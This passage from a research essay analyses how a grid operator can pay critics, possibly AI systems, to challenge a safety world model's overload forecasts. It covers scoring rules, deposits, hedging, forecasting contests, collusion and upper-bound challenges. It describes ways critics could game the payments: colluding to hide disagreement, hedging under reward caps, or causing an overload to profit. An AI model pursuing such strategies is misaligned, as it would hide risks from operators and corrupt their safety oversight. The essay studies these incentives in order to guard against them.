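Waiving only the overall losses is less damaging but still pays a critic that knows nothing. Suppose the operator settles accounts after every hundred plans and cancels any negative total. A critic that always says 5% when the true probability is 2% would otherwise lose about £900 per hundred plans on average. With negative totals cancelled, it gains about £85 on average, because it keeps its winnings from the occasional batch with four or more overloads.

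Developers can make the same mistake when they train an AI critic with rewards that aren't money. If they replace negative rewards with zero, training pushes the critic towards forecasts of 100%.

A deposit solves the problem only if it covers the most a critic could lose on its forecast. A critic that states q above the model's p can lose q² − p² points, which comes to £21 for a forecast of 5% and £9,996 for a forecast of 100%. If the operator asked every critic for a flat £21, a critic that believes the probability is 2% would still earn about £172 per plan on average by reporting 100%. The flat deposit would have to exceed £196 to make this unprofitable. The operator should therefore calculate the deposit from the forecast, or refuse any forecast whose possible loss the deposit doesn't cover.

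The deposit also has to cover every pending plan. A critic with a hundred unresolved forecasts of 5% needs £2,100, since all hundred plans might pass without an overload. If a research group can't afford this, the operator can lower the stakes for that group. This reduces gains and losses equally, so the group still does best by forecasting honestly.

### Which plans should the critic forecast?

Choosing which plans to challenge doesn't help an uninformed critic, provided it chooses before the outcomes are known. If the model is right about every plan, a critic that departs from its forecasts expects to lose on whichever plans it picks. But critics mustn't be able to withdraw challenges later. A critic that forecasts a 5% risk on a thousand plans and withdraws from all those without an overload would keep £579 for each overload, or £11,580 in total if the true risk is 2%, instead of losing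 £9,000. The operator should hold the deposit on any withdrawn forecast until the plan resolves.

An ignorant critic could also make money by causing the event. A program that controls enough electricity demand could forecast a 100% chance of an overload and then cause one, earning £9,604. No scoring rule prevents this, so the operator has to exclude critics that can influence the outcomes.

The critic's choice of plans matters more for what the results show about the model. Suppose the model is wrong on only 100 of 10,000 plans, giving a probability of 2% when the true figure is 5%. A critic that finds those plans and challenges only them expects to earn £900, and deserves it. But its average advantage of £9 per challenged plan shows nothing about the other 9,900. Averaged over all 10,000 plans, the advantage is only 9p.

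Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* studies a related problem at academic journals, where a researcher can run many tests and submit only the favourable ones. The editor can respond by randomly auditing tests from a list fixed beforehand. A grid operator could similarly draw plans at random and require each critic to forecast all of them. A specialist critic would lose nothing on plans it has no view about, because it can repeat the model's forecast and receive zero.

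A random sample is a poor way to find a narrow fault, though. If the operator draws 500 of the 10,000 plans, only about five will be among the hundred that the model gets wrong, and the critic's expected earnings fall from £900 to £45. Multiplying the payments by 20 would restore them, but five plans would still be far too few to show that the critic was right. The operator should probably let critics choose which plans to challenge, which gives them a reason to look for narrow faults, and use a separate random sample to estimate the model's overall accuracy.

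## When does an informed critic hedge or exaggerate?

The proof that honesty pays best assumes that the critic tries to maximize the expected payment for its own forecast. A critic has a slightly different goal if it is risk-averse, competes for a single prize or shares its earnings with other critics. It may then state a probability that differs from its own estimate, even if it is well informed about the plans.

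### Why caution favours the model's forecast

A critic that repeats the world model's forecast receives zero whatever happens. Any other forecast is a gamble, so if the model's forecast is 2% and a cautious critic believes 5%, the critic will state something in between.

Suppose the critic has £100, the operator pays £1,000 per Brier point, and the critic maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, a standard way to model moderate caution. Stating 5% would leave it with £157.90 after an overload and £97.90 otherwise. Let W₁ be its wealth after an overload and W₀ its wealth after a quiet day. Raising q by a small amount increases W₁ in proportion to 1 − q and reduces W₀ in proportion to q. Under log utility an extra pound is worth 1/W, so at the best forecast

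b(1 − q)/W₁ = (1 − b)q/W₀,

which rearranges to

q/(1 − q) = [b/(1 − b)] × W₀/W₁.

The critic reports its real odds of an overload multiplied by the ratio of its wealth on a quiet day to its wealth after an overload. If it believes the probability of an overload is b = 5%, it reports q ≈ 3.7%, which leaves it with about £134 after an overload or £99 on a quiet day.

The size of the payments matters a great deal:

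| Payment per Brier point | Critic's report | Share of the honest critic's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 2.5% | 31% |
| £1,000 | 3.7% | 83% |
| £100 | 4.8% | 99% |

A cautious critic moves its forecast toward the model's 2% but never past it, so the operator still learns that the critic thinks 2% is too low. However, the hedged forecast makes the model look better than it is. If the true risk is 5%, a critic that states 3.7% needs about 210 plans before it can expect 20-to-1 evidence for its forecast over the model's, instead of the 184 it would need if it stated 5%.

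Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that under every proper scoring rule, a risk-averse forecaster shades towards whichever report pays the same in both outcomes. For an ordinary Brier score that report is 50%, and for the score difference it is the world model's forecast, p. They tested the ordinary case with 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, who bet on dice rolls with probabilities from 3% to 90%. On average, participants overstated the low probabilities and understated the high ones. The reports became more distorted when the payments were ten times larger, with a top prize slightly above a graduate's monthly starting salary. People who received a flat fee gave less biased but noisier answers.

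Lowering the stakes and spreading the money over many plans works for the log-utility critic above, but Armantier and Treich warn that it doesn't work for every critic. For some kinds of risk aversion, a moderate cut in payments increases the shading, and only very small payments are sure to remove it.

A critic can also exaggerate out of caution if an overload would cost it money elsewhere. If the critic with £100 stands to lose £80 in an overload, perhaps through a penalty in another contract, it does best by stating 5.5%, because the larger payment works as insurance. If it can also bet on the overload elsewhere, the operator may learn nothing from its forecast. Suppose a bookmaker offers 24 to 1, which implies a probability of 4%. Armantier and Treich show that, over a range of beliefs, such a forecaster reports exactly 4% and adjusts only the size of its bet. The operator therefore needs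 to know what else a critic stands to gain or lose from an overload.

### Payment in lottery tickets

Another remedy from economics is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. A person who can only win or not win gains nothing by reducing the spread of payments, so they want the highest overall chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. If a proper scoring rule sets that chance, an honest forecast maximizes it. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, found that this method brought people's reports closer to the true probabilities than the ordinary Brier payment did. *Replication* confirmed the result with separate groups of people using each method.

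For the grid critic, the chance of winning could be

½ + ½[S(q, y) − S(p, y)].

Under the lottery, a critic that states 5% wins with probability 52.9% after an overload and 49.9% after a quiet day. If 5% is correct, its overall chance of winning is 50.045%, compared with 50% for a critic that copies the model. To match the usual £10,000 per point, the prize would have to be £20,000, and the operator would have to charge £10,000 for entry so that copying earned nothing on average. The lottery removes the reason to hedge or exaggerate, but it makes taking part much riskier, and few cautious critics would pay £10,000 for a roughly even chance of winning £20,000.

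People also don't respond to the lottery as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told participants the probability that a computer had chosen a red urn, then asked them to report it. They also told participants that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning $8. They varied only how much of the payment scheme participants could see.

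| What participants saw | Wrong reports | Wrong reports when the answer wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances attached to each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Participants who saw the figures tended to move their reports towards 50%. Their attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, didn't predict who would do this. They may have thought the payoffs made it a good trade. If the true chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. According to *Do We Need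 Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that such incentive schemes don't always produce better data than simply asking people.

With human critics, the operator might therefore do better to explain that honesty pays best and leave the formula for those who ask.

### Could an AI critic be risk-averse?

All these experiments involved people. An AI critic trained to maximise its average reward has no reason to avoid risk in that reward. It can still learn to act cautiously if each extra unit of payment adds less reward than the one before.

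For example, developers might cap rewards at 0.02 Brier points to keep training stable. If the model forecasts a 2% chance of an overload, a critic that says 3.0% reaches the cap when an overload happens. A higher forecast earns nothing more if an overload happens and loses more if none does, so a critic that believes 5% learns to say 3.0%. Multiplying all rewards by a smaller constant would have kept training stable without this incentive to understate.

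If a critic pays its deposits from past winnings and has to stop when the money runs out, it also has reason to avoid large losses now, even if it cares only about its average long-run profit. The operator can reduce this need for caution by funding the deposits, as long as the critic's final payment still reflects its losses.

A language model not trained on the payment might reproduce human habits, such as shifting its reports towards 50%. The operator can check for this by including some events whose probabilities it knows, as Danz and colleagues did. In Armantier and Treich's theory, a risk-averse forecaster's report always rises with its belief, unless the forecaster can also bet elsewhere. So if tests show that a critic reports 3.7% when the probability is 5%, the operator can convert its other reports in the same way. The conversion holds only for the same stakes and the same model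 forecast, because the shading depends on both.

### When only the best critic wins

Most forecasting contests give prizes only to the top-ranked forecasters. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that this changes what forecasters should report. In their model, two forecasters each receive a proper score plus a bonus for beating the other, and the bonus typically pushes both towards more extreme probabilities.

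*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and the other thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a 20% chance. If it instead states more than 90%, it wins whenever the event happens, which raises its chance of winning to 80%. Real contestants do this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games said he had modelled his rivals' entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

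When a harm is rare, the same incentive can lead a critic to forecast less risk than the model does, even if it believes the risk is higher. Suppose the operator gives a prize to any critic that outscores the model on a single plan. The model forecasts a 2% chance of an overload, and a critic believes the chance is 5%. If the critic states anything above 2%, it wins only if an overload happens. If it states 1%, it wins whenever no overload happens, which it expects 95% of the time.

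Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that a forecaster who knows far more than its rivals can improve its chance of winning by hedging, even in a contest with many events. Many organisers assume that more events make honesty the best strategy, because luck should matter less. In the paper's example, each event is the toss of a biased coin, and only one forecaster knows which side each coin favours. Suppose the favoured side comes up 90% of the time and the other forecasters say 50% for every coin. If the informed forecaster honestly says 90%, it beats them as long as more than 70% of the coins land on their favoured side, since 70% is halfway between the two forecasts. If it says 70%, it needs only more than 60%. Hedging worsens its average score but makes it more likely to win. Once there are enough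 coins, hedging in this way beats every nearly honest strategy, however many more coins are added.

The grid critic faces the same choice. Suppose the model states a 2% risk, the true risk is 5%, and the critic wins a prize if its total Brier score over 100 plans is higher than the model's. If the critic states 5%, it needs at least four overloads to win, which gives it a 74% chance. If it states 3%, it needs only three, and its chance rises to 88%. If the model's 2% is correct, a critic that knows nothing more can state 1.9% and win whenever there is at most one overload, which happens 40% of the time. If it were paid the score difference instead, it would expect to lose a little.

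Monroe and colleagues also find a case where the folklore is roughly right. Two contestants will report nearly what they believe if each thinks it has a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure of the outcomes and the other's forecasts. Their chance of winning then rises almost linearly with their score. These conditions are hard to meet over many events, because a difference in skill eventually shows.

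With more competitors, exaggerating can greatly improve a forecaster's chance of winning a prize. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest of ten yes-or-no questions with prizes for the top five of 35 forecasters. The most successful were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and randomly changed it to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached the top five less often than unskilled ones.

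### Can a contest reward honesty?

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty cannot be strictly the best strategy in a contest where the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do just as well as honest ones.

They therefore choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score S scaled to lie between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

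1/n + (1/n)[S(rᵢ, y) − average score of the others].

These probabilities are never negative and always sum to one. Each forecaster's report affects its chance of winning only through its own score, so honesty is best. For a critic competing against the world model, this is the same lottery as before and has the same weakness, since a critic that correctly reports 5% wins only 50.045% of the time and the model wins the rest. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest reporting favours the more accurate of two forecasters more strongly when there is only one event.

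One proposal for many events is to hold a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but the method guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent. In the grid example, the critic would need about 3.3 million plans to have a 95% chance of winning the most lotteries, while an honest critic would need only about 570 to have the same chance of beating the model on total score.

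Organisers have been reluctant to choose winners at random, so *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach. It attributes the poor incentives to noise in outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score despite being nearly right. WOMAC instead compares each forecast with the average forecast of the contestant's most accurate peers, chosen by their record on the other questions. It leaves out the contestant's own forecasts.

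They tested this on two sets of past forecasts. One came from a contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters, and the other from an American intelligence research programme, with 58 questions and 304 forecasters. They repeatedly scored everyone on between 5 and 40 questions, then checked how well those scores predicted accuracy on ten other questions. In both sets, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy better than ordinary Brier scores did. Averaging the forecasts of roughly the best 5% of forecasters worked well.

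This is good evidence that WOMAC identifies skill faster, but past forecasts can't show whether contestants would report more honestly under it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the organiser can score forecasts against the true probabilities, under assumptions about how beliefs are distributed, but they don't prove this for WOMAC itself. WOMAC also seems a poor fit for safety critics. If one critic correctly forecasts 5% while its best peers all forecast 2%, WOMAC treats the correct forecast as the error. Paying the score difference on every plan avoids the incentive to misreport in order to win, since a critic then gains nothing by finishing ahead of the others.

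### Improper rules on forecasting platforms

Even an operator that pays every critic can make a proper scoring rule improper by how it combines the scores. Sempere and Lawsen found this mistake on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two platforms where people forecast political events and can revise their forecasts daily. The platforms averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time the question was open. But a question such as "Will this minister leave office within a year?" closes as soon as the minister leaves, so the early forecasts make up the whole average if the minister leaves early, but only a small part of it if the minister stays.

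In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and can't happen later. An early forecast of x counts fully if the event happens and has a weight of 2/52 if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore wants to minimise

0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²,

and the minimum is at x = 74%. This is the same distortion that arises when an operator scores every overload but only some quiet days. If a switching plan stayed in force for 30 days and all of its 5% risk fell on the first day, this rule would reward a first-day forecast of 61%.

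Dividing by the question's planned length, even when it closes early, fixes the problem. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem during the government tournament in which it first competed, but the other participants voted against changing the rule. Its professional forecasters use a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

Sempere and Lawsen describe a related problem with ranking forecasters by their average score relative to the crowd's. Forecasters then have an incentive to skip any question that would lower their average, even if they know more than the crowd. If ranked this way, a grid critic that averages £9 per plan would keep quiet about a plan on which it expected to earn £4. Paying each critic its total earnings across plans removes this incentive.

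They also point out that a forecaster can improve a relative score by opening fake accounts that make bad forecasts. That wouldn't help a critic who is scored against the world model's locked forecast.

### When critics agree on a number

Two critics that the operator pays separately can collude like the three rain forecasters described earlier. Suppose one believes the risk of an overload is 4% and the other 10%. If both report 7%, their combined Brier score changes as follows.

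| Outcome | Honest reports of 4% and 10% | Both report 7% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | −1.7316 | −1.7298 | +0.0018 |
| No overload | −0.0116 | −0.0098 | +0.0018 |

At £10,000 per point, they have £18 more to share whatever happens. The gain in points is the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the average, 0.03² + 0.03², so doubling their disagreement quadruples the gain.

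Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events allows a riskless gain like this, which they call arbitrage. Each forecast r has a gap between its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. This gap is 2r − 1 under the Brier score and the logarithm of the odds under the log score. If both critics report the forecast whose gap is the average of their honest forecasts' gaps, their combined score changes by the same amount in both outcomes. That amount must be positive. If the shared forecast were the true probability, a strictly proper rule would give it a higher expected score than either honest forecast, and the change in score is the same whatever the true probability is. Under the log score, the two critics would both report 6.4% and gain 0.0145 points.

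The colluders don't have to know about each other. Chun and Shachter describe an intermediary, such as a website, that collects forecasts and promises to pay each person what their honest forecast would have earned. It submits the average forecast on everyone's behalf and keeps the difference between what it receives and what it pays out. The intermediary doesn't need to know anything about the events. A company that runs many different critics could do the same.

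The hidden disagreement matters more to the operator than the £18, since a gap between 4% and 10% might have been a good reason to inspect the plan. Chun and Shachter note an exception when the operator uses only the average forecast and pays by the Brier score, because collusion then leaves that average unchanged.

Sequential payment removes colluding critics' riskless gain if they report consecutively, because their total payment then depends only on the last report. The gain returns if an outsider reports between them and doesn't react to their reports.

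Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment could prevent arbitrage. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, proved that some can, using the mechanism from Neyman's thesis described earlier. With m critics, the mechanism subtracts (m − 1)² times the others' score from each critic's own. It needs the correction term only to handle cases where critics rule out an outcome completely. Without that term, two critics each receive their own score minus the other's, so their total is always zero and coordinating cannot raise it.

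Three critics are enough to show why this works. Let eᵢ = rᵢ − y be each critic's error, and suppose the first two collude. Their combined payment is

−e₁² − e₂² + (e₂ + e₃)² + (e₁ + e₃)² = 2e₃(e₁ + e₂ + e₃).

The squares of the colluders' errors cancel in their total payment, so replacing reports of 4% and 10% with two reports of 7% doesn't change it. e₃ is negative if there is an overload and positive if there isn't, so changing the sum of their reports raises their total payment in one case and lowers it in the other.

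This protection creates serious problems for a grid operator. Suppose the operator measures all the scores relative to the model's, which affects neither honesty nor arbitrage. If three critics all correctly say 5%, each expects to receive 0.0009 − 4 × 0.0009 = −0.0027 points, a loss of £27 per plan. They would take part only for a fixed fee, which would also attract critics that know nothing.

The mechanism also still allows the collusion mentioned earlier, which pays only on average. Suppose the two colluders believe the probability is 5% and the third critic reports 2%. By the formula above, the colluders expect to gain 0.006 points, or £60, if both report 0% instead of 5%. Under plain score differences, two critics with the same belief have no reason to collude. An operator worried about overloads should probably rather lose £18 to critics that average their forecasts than pay critics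 for hiding a risk they both see.

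## What if the world model gives a range or an upper bound instead of one probability?

A safety world model may give only an upper bound, such as at most a 5% chance that a plan will cause an overload. The operator then can't pay critics the usual score difference with 5% in place of p. If the true risk is 2%, a critic that forecasts 2% would earn £9 per plan even though the bound is correct. The operator needs a payment rule that lets critics profit only when the true risk is above the bound.

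### Why a model may give a range

Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper bound on the probability of harm as a safety guarantee, and they want the world model to include too many possible effects rather than too few. One reason is Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a probability and which human behaviour is likely to create. A model that predicted people accurately might be too complicated for anyone to inspect, so they suggest that the model list a set of ways people might behave. The verifier then checks the safety specification against every one of them. Suppose a switching plan has a 1% risk of an overload if drivers charge their electric cars at different times of night, and a 3% risk if they all start at once. Without a probability for each behaviour, the model can only give a range of 1% to 3%, and the verifier has to use 3%.

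A model may also have several theories that fit the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of these theories is right, but we don't know which. The average of the theories' forecasts could then be too low, but the highest can't be. Since some theories are more plausible than others, their method multiplies each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, and uses the forecast of the theory with the largest product. If one theory predicts a 1% chance of harm and another predicts 5%, the method uses 5% until the data make the first theory more than five times as plausible as the second.

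With enough independent observations, this upper bound is at least as high as the true risk. The proof assumes that the true theory is one of the model's candidates. If it isn't, the bound may be too low, and a critic could be the first to notice.

### When is a bound calibrated?

A cautious upper bound can be calibrated even if harm is rarer than the bound. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a set of ranges calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If the model gives an upper bound of 3% for each of a thousand plans, any number of overloads up to 30 is compatible with those bounds. More than 30 could still occur by chance, and would almost half the time if the true risk were exactly 3%.

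Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, reach a similar one-sided standard by comparing a forecaster to an insurer. The insurer covers the losses of someone who acts on the forecasts, and the forecasts determine the premiums. They call a forecaster "sub-calibrated" if the premiums are enough to cover the losses in the worst case. This standard allows the insurer to charge too much but not too little, which would eventually bankrupt it.

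### Paying for challenges to an upper bound

No published work appears to set out a payment for challenging a bound, but one follows from the properties of proper scoring rules. Let u be the model's upper bound and q the critic's forecast. The operator pays

S(max(q, u), y) − S(u, y).

A forecast at or below u counts as u and earns nothing. A forecast above u earns the ordinary score difference against u. Under the Brier score, if the critic believes the probability is b, its expected payment from a forecast above u is

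(u − b)² − (q − b)².

If b is above u, the expected payment is largest at q = b, so the critic reports honestly and expects (b − u)². If b is at or below u, any q above u is further from b than u is, so an objection has a negative expected payment. The critic then does best with any forecast up to u, including its real belief. Other strictly proper rules give the same result because the expected score always gets worse as a forecast moves away from the forecaster's belief in either direction, as *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves.

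If the upper bound u holds, a critic who forecasts a higher probability q loses at least (q − u)² per plan on average, and more if the true risk is below u. The table shows the average payment for u = 0.001 and q = 0.004.

| True risk | Does the bound hold? | Average payment | At £10,000 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | −0.000015 | −15p |
| 0.0005 | Yes | −0.000012 | −12p |
| 0.001 | Yes | −0.000009 | −9p |
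| 0.002 | No | −0.000003 | −3p |
| 0.004 | No | +0.000009 | +9p |

In the fourth row, the bound is false, but the critic still loses money because it exaggerated the risk. It would have profited by stating any probability between 0.001 and 0.003. A critic's loss therefore doesn't prove that the bound holds.

The payment can also reveal false bounds that a simple count misses. On the mixed grid described earlier, a tenth of the plans carry an 11% risk and the rest carry 1%. A model that gives an upper bound of 3% for every plan passes Höltgen's test, because about 20 overloads occur per thousand plans, well below the 30 that the bound allows. But a critic that recognises the risky plans would earn an average of £64 on each of them, or £6,400 per thousand plans overall.

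An upper bound gives critics no reason to reveal information about risks below it. If the bound is 3%, a critic with evidence that the risk is 2.5% and one with evidence that it is 0.1% both earn nothing.

If the world model gives a range with two ends, the operator can score the critic's forecast against the nearer end and pay nothing for a forecast inside the range. By the same argument, honesty is an optimal strategy, and it is the only optimal one if the critic's belief is outside the range.

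### Testing whether the bound holds

The likelihood ratio works as a test of the bound without any change. Each harmful outcome multiplies the critic's ratio by q/u, and each harmless one multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − u). If the true risk is t, the average multiplier is

t × q/u + (1 − t) × (1 − q)/(1 − u).

This equals 1 when t = u. Because q is above u, it decreases linearly as t decreases, so it is at most 1 for every true risk up to u. The ratio is therefore a valid e-value, the measure of evidence introduced earlier. If the bound holds for every plan, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the risk varies from plan to plan.

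Henzi and Ziegel use the same ratio to test whether one forecast is at least as good as a rival under every proper scoring rule. When the rival is higher, this holds exactly when the risk is no higher than the first forecast, so their proof also covers tests of an upper bound.

With a bound of u = 0.001 and a critic's forecast of q = 0.004, a correct critic can expect the ratio to reach 20 after about 1,175 plans. If no harm occurs, the ratio falls to 1/20 after about a thousand plans. That is strong evidence against the critic's 0.004 but much weaker evidence for the bound, because a risk of 0.002, twice the bound, would still give a 14% chance of no harm in a thousand plans.

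Some bounds come with a confidence level, such as "at most 3%, with 95% confidence". If this means that the bound may fail on one plan in twenty, the overall risk could be as high as 0.95 × 3% + 5%, or 7.85%, because those plans could be certain to cause harm. An operator testing the claim on randomly chosen plans should use 7.85% as u. A critic that can identify the exceptions will still profit from challenging them at 3%. Its information is useful, but its profit doesn't refute the model's claim, which allows for exceptions.

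### Why no ordinary score rewards honest ranges

An operator might also want to score the model's ranges, or let critics answer with ranges. Scoring ranges is much harder than scoring single probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved an early impossibility result in 2012. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a version for any fixed score that depends only on the reported range and the outcome. No such score is strictly proper, and any that is proper must give every report the same score.

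Suppose a forecaster believes only that the risk is between 2% and 5%. To ensure that no other report would score better than this honest range, the range must score at least as well on average as "exactly r" whenever the true risk is some r between 2% and 5%. But it mustn't score better, or a forecaster that was sure of r would pretend to be unsure. The two expected scores must therefore be equal for every r in the range.

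The Brier score can't satisfy this. An honest forecaster that knows the risk expects a score of −0.0196 if the risk is 2% and −0.0475 if it is 5%. Any single report has one score for "yes" and one for "no", so its expected score changes in a straight line with the true risk. If a report of "2% to 5%" matched both figures, its expected score at 3.5% would therefore be −0.03355, halfway between them. A forecaster that was sure of 3.5% would expect only −0.03378 from saying so, and would do better to claim the range. If the operator lowered the range's score to prevent this, an unsure forecaster could do better by naming a single figure. An honest forecaster's expected score curves in the same way under every strictly proper rule for single probabilities, so each of these rules must reward either claiming a range when sure or naming a single figure when unsure.

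Fröhlich and Williamson respond by scoring a range according to the decision it leads to. The user chooses the action with the best worst-case result over the range, and the forecaster's score depends on how that action turns out. If the true risk varies within some set of values, reporting that set does at least as well in the worst case as any other report. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because other reports can do equally well. For example, with a 3% limit, "2% to 5%" and "exactly 5%" both lead the operator to block the plan, so they get the same score.

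They also find that the forecast with the best score can underestimate the losses from relying on it. In one experiment, they used American census data to predict whether people had jobs, and judged each forecast by the state where it did worst. Their range forecast consisted of the predictions of fifty models, one trained on each state. When a missed "yes" was penalized 7/3 times as heavily as a false one, the range forecast's loss was 0.127, compared with 0.105 for a single-probability forecast trained for that decision. But across their datasets, the range forecasts almost always gave adequate warning of the losses, while single-probability forecasts were sometimes far too optimistic. For a safety model, that warning may justify a somewhat worse score.

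An ordinary score can still produce an upper bound if the forecaster is cautious enough. Schervish and colleagues show that if a forecaster has a range of probabilities and maximises its worst expected Brier score, it reports the value in the range closest to 50%. A forecaster whose range is 2% to 5% therefore reports 5%. The operator gets a cautious figure for a rare harm, but doesn't see the lower end of the range.

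### Ranges too wide to be wrong

A model that always gives a range of 0% to 100% leaves critics nothing to challenge. Höltgen points out that such a model passes his calibration test. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that any range containing all the true probabilities is sub-calibrated, so this one is too.

If developers train a world model only to minimise what good critics win from it, it can learn to give the range from 0 to 1, which is uninformative. Schervish and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bookmaker must quote prices for a bet to a gambler who already knows the outcome. If the bookmaker has to buy and sell at the same price, it loses money at any price strictly between 0 and 1. If it may quote separate prices, it can offer to buy at 0 and sell at 1. It is then guaranteed to neither win nor lose, but its quotes reveal nothing about what it believes.

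A fixed safety limit provides some protection against vague ranges. An operator with a 3% limit blocks every plan whose range extends above 3%, so a model that gives wide ranges is useless and its developers have a reason to narrow them. But if the model gives "0% to 3%" for every plan, no plan is blocked and the operator learns little about which ones are safe. Developers who earn money from approved plans might also narrow the ranges too far.

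### Charging for width

A score can penalise vagueness. *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (Konek, 2023) proposes scores that average two kinds of error, roughly the false judgments a forecast contains and the true ones it leaves out. A forecast of "0% to 100%" contains almost no judgments, so few of them are false, but it leaves out many true ones.

Singh and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by adding randomness. The operator announces several ways of turning a range into a decision and the probability of using each, then picks one at random after the forecaster reports. On the grid, for example, the operator could draw a random point from the range and give the model that point's Brier score. They prove that such schemes can make an honest range strictly the best report, if the forecaster resolves its own uncertainty in the same way the operator draws.

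An AI system trained on these scores has no reason to do that. If the range has midpoint m and width w, and the true risk is t, the random draw costs on average

(m − t)² + w²/12

more than stating t exactly. Training would therefore push the model towards a single number. At £10,000 per point, a range of 1% to 5% around a true risk of 3% would cost £1.33 per plan. This is a sensible charge if the operator wants the model's best estimate, but it would also eliminate the caution that justified the range.

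An explicit fee has a similar problem. Suppose the developers pay £2 per plan for every percentage point in their upper bound, and also pay the critics' winnings. If the true risk is 5% and a critic knows it, the developers' costs per plan are as follows.

| Upper bound | Fee | Critic's winnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £10 | £0 | £10 |
| 4% | £8 | £1 | £9 |
| 3% | £6 | £4 | £10 |

The developers do best by stating a false bound of 4%, one percentage point below the true risk. The critic's expected winnings grow with the square of the error, so a small understatement costs the developers almost nothing, while the fee falls steadily as the stated bound drops. Making the critics' payments ten times larger would only reduce the understatement to a tenth of a point. If the true risk were 0.1%, the original fee would lead the developers to state a bound of zero.

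A fee works better if the operator can measure the risk, for instance by replaying each plan thousands of times in a simulator. The operator can then charge the developers a fee for each percentage point in the bound, plus twenty times that fee for each point by which the measured risk exceeds the bound. Raising the bound slightly lowers the developers' expected fees as long as they see more than a 1 in 20 chance that the measured risk will be higher, so they do best by stating a bound they are 95% sure of. A single yes-or-no outcome can't replace the measured risk, because it doesn't show how far the risk exceeded the bound.

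Without a good simulator, the operator should probably require both a best estimate and an upper bound for each plan. It can use the bound to decide whether the plan goes ahead. Critics can challenge the estimate using the ordinary score difference and the bound using the payment above, so they can still challenge a poor estimate when the bound is wide. If the model can't give a best estimate because it can't assign probabilities to what people will do, it can give one forecast for each behaviour. In the car-charging example, it would forecast 1% if drivers charge at different times and 3% if they all start at once. The operator can observe which happens and score the matching forecast.
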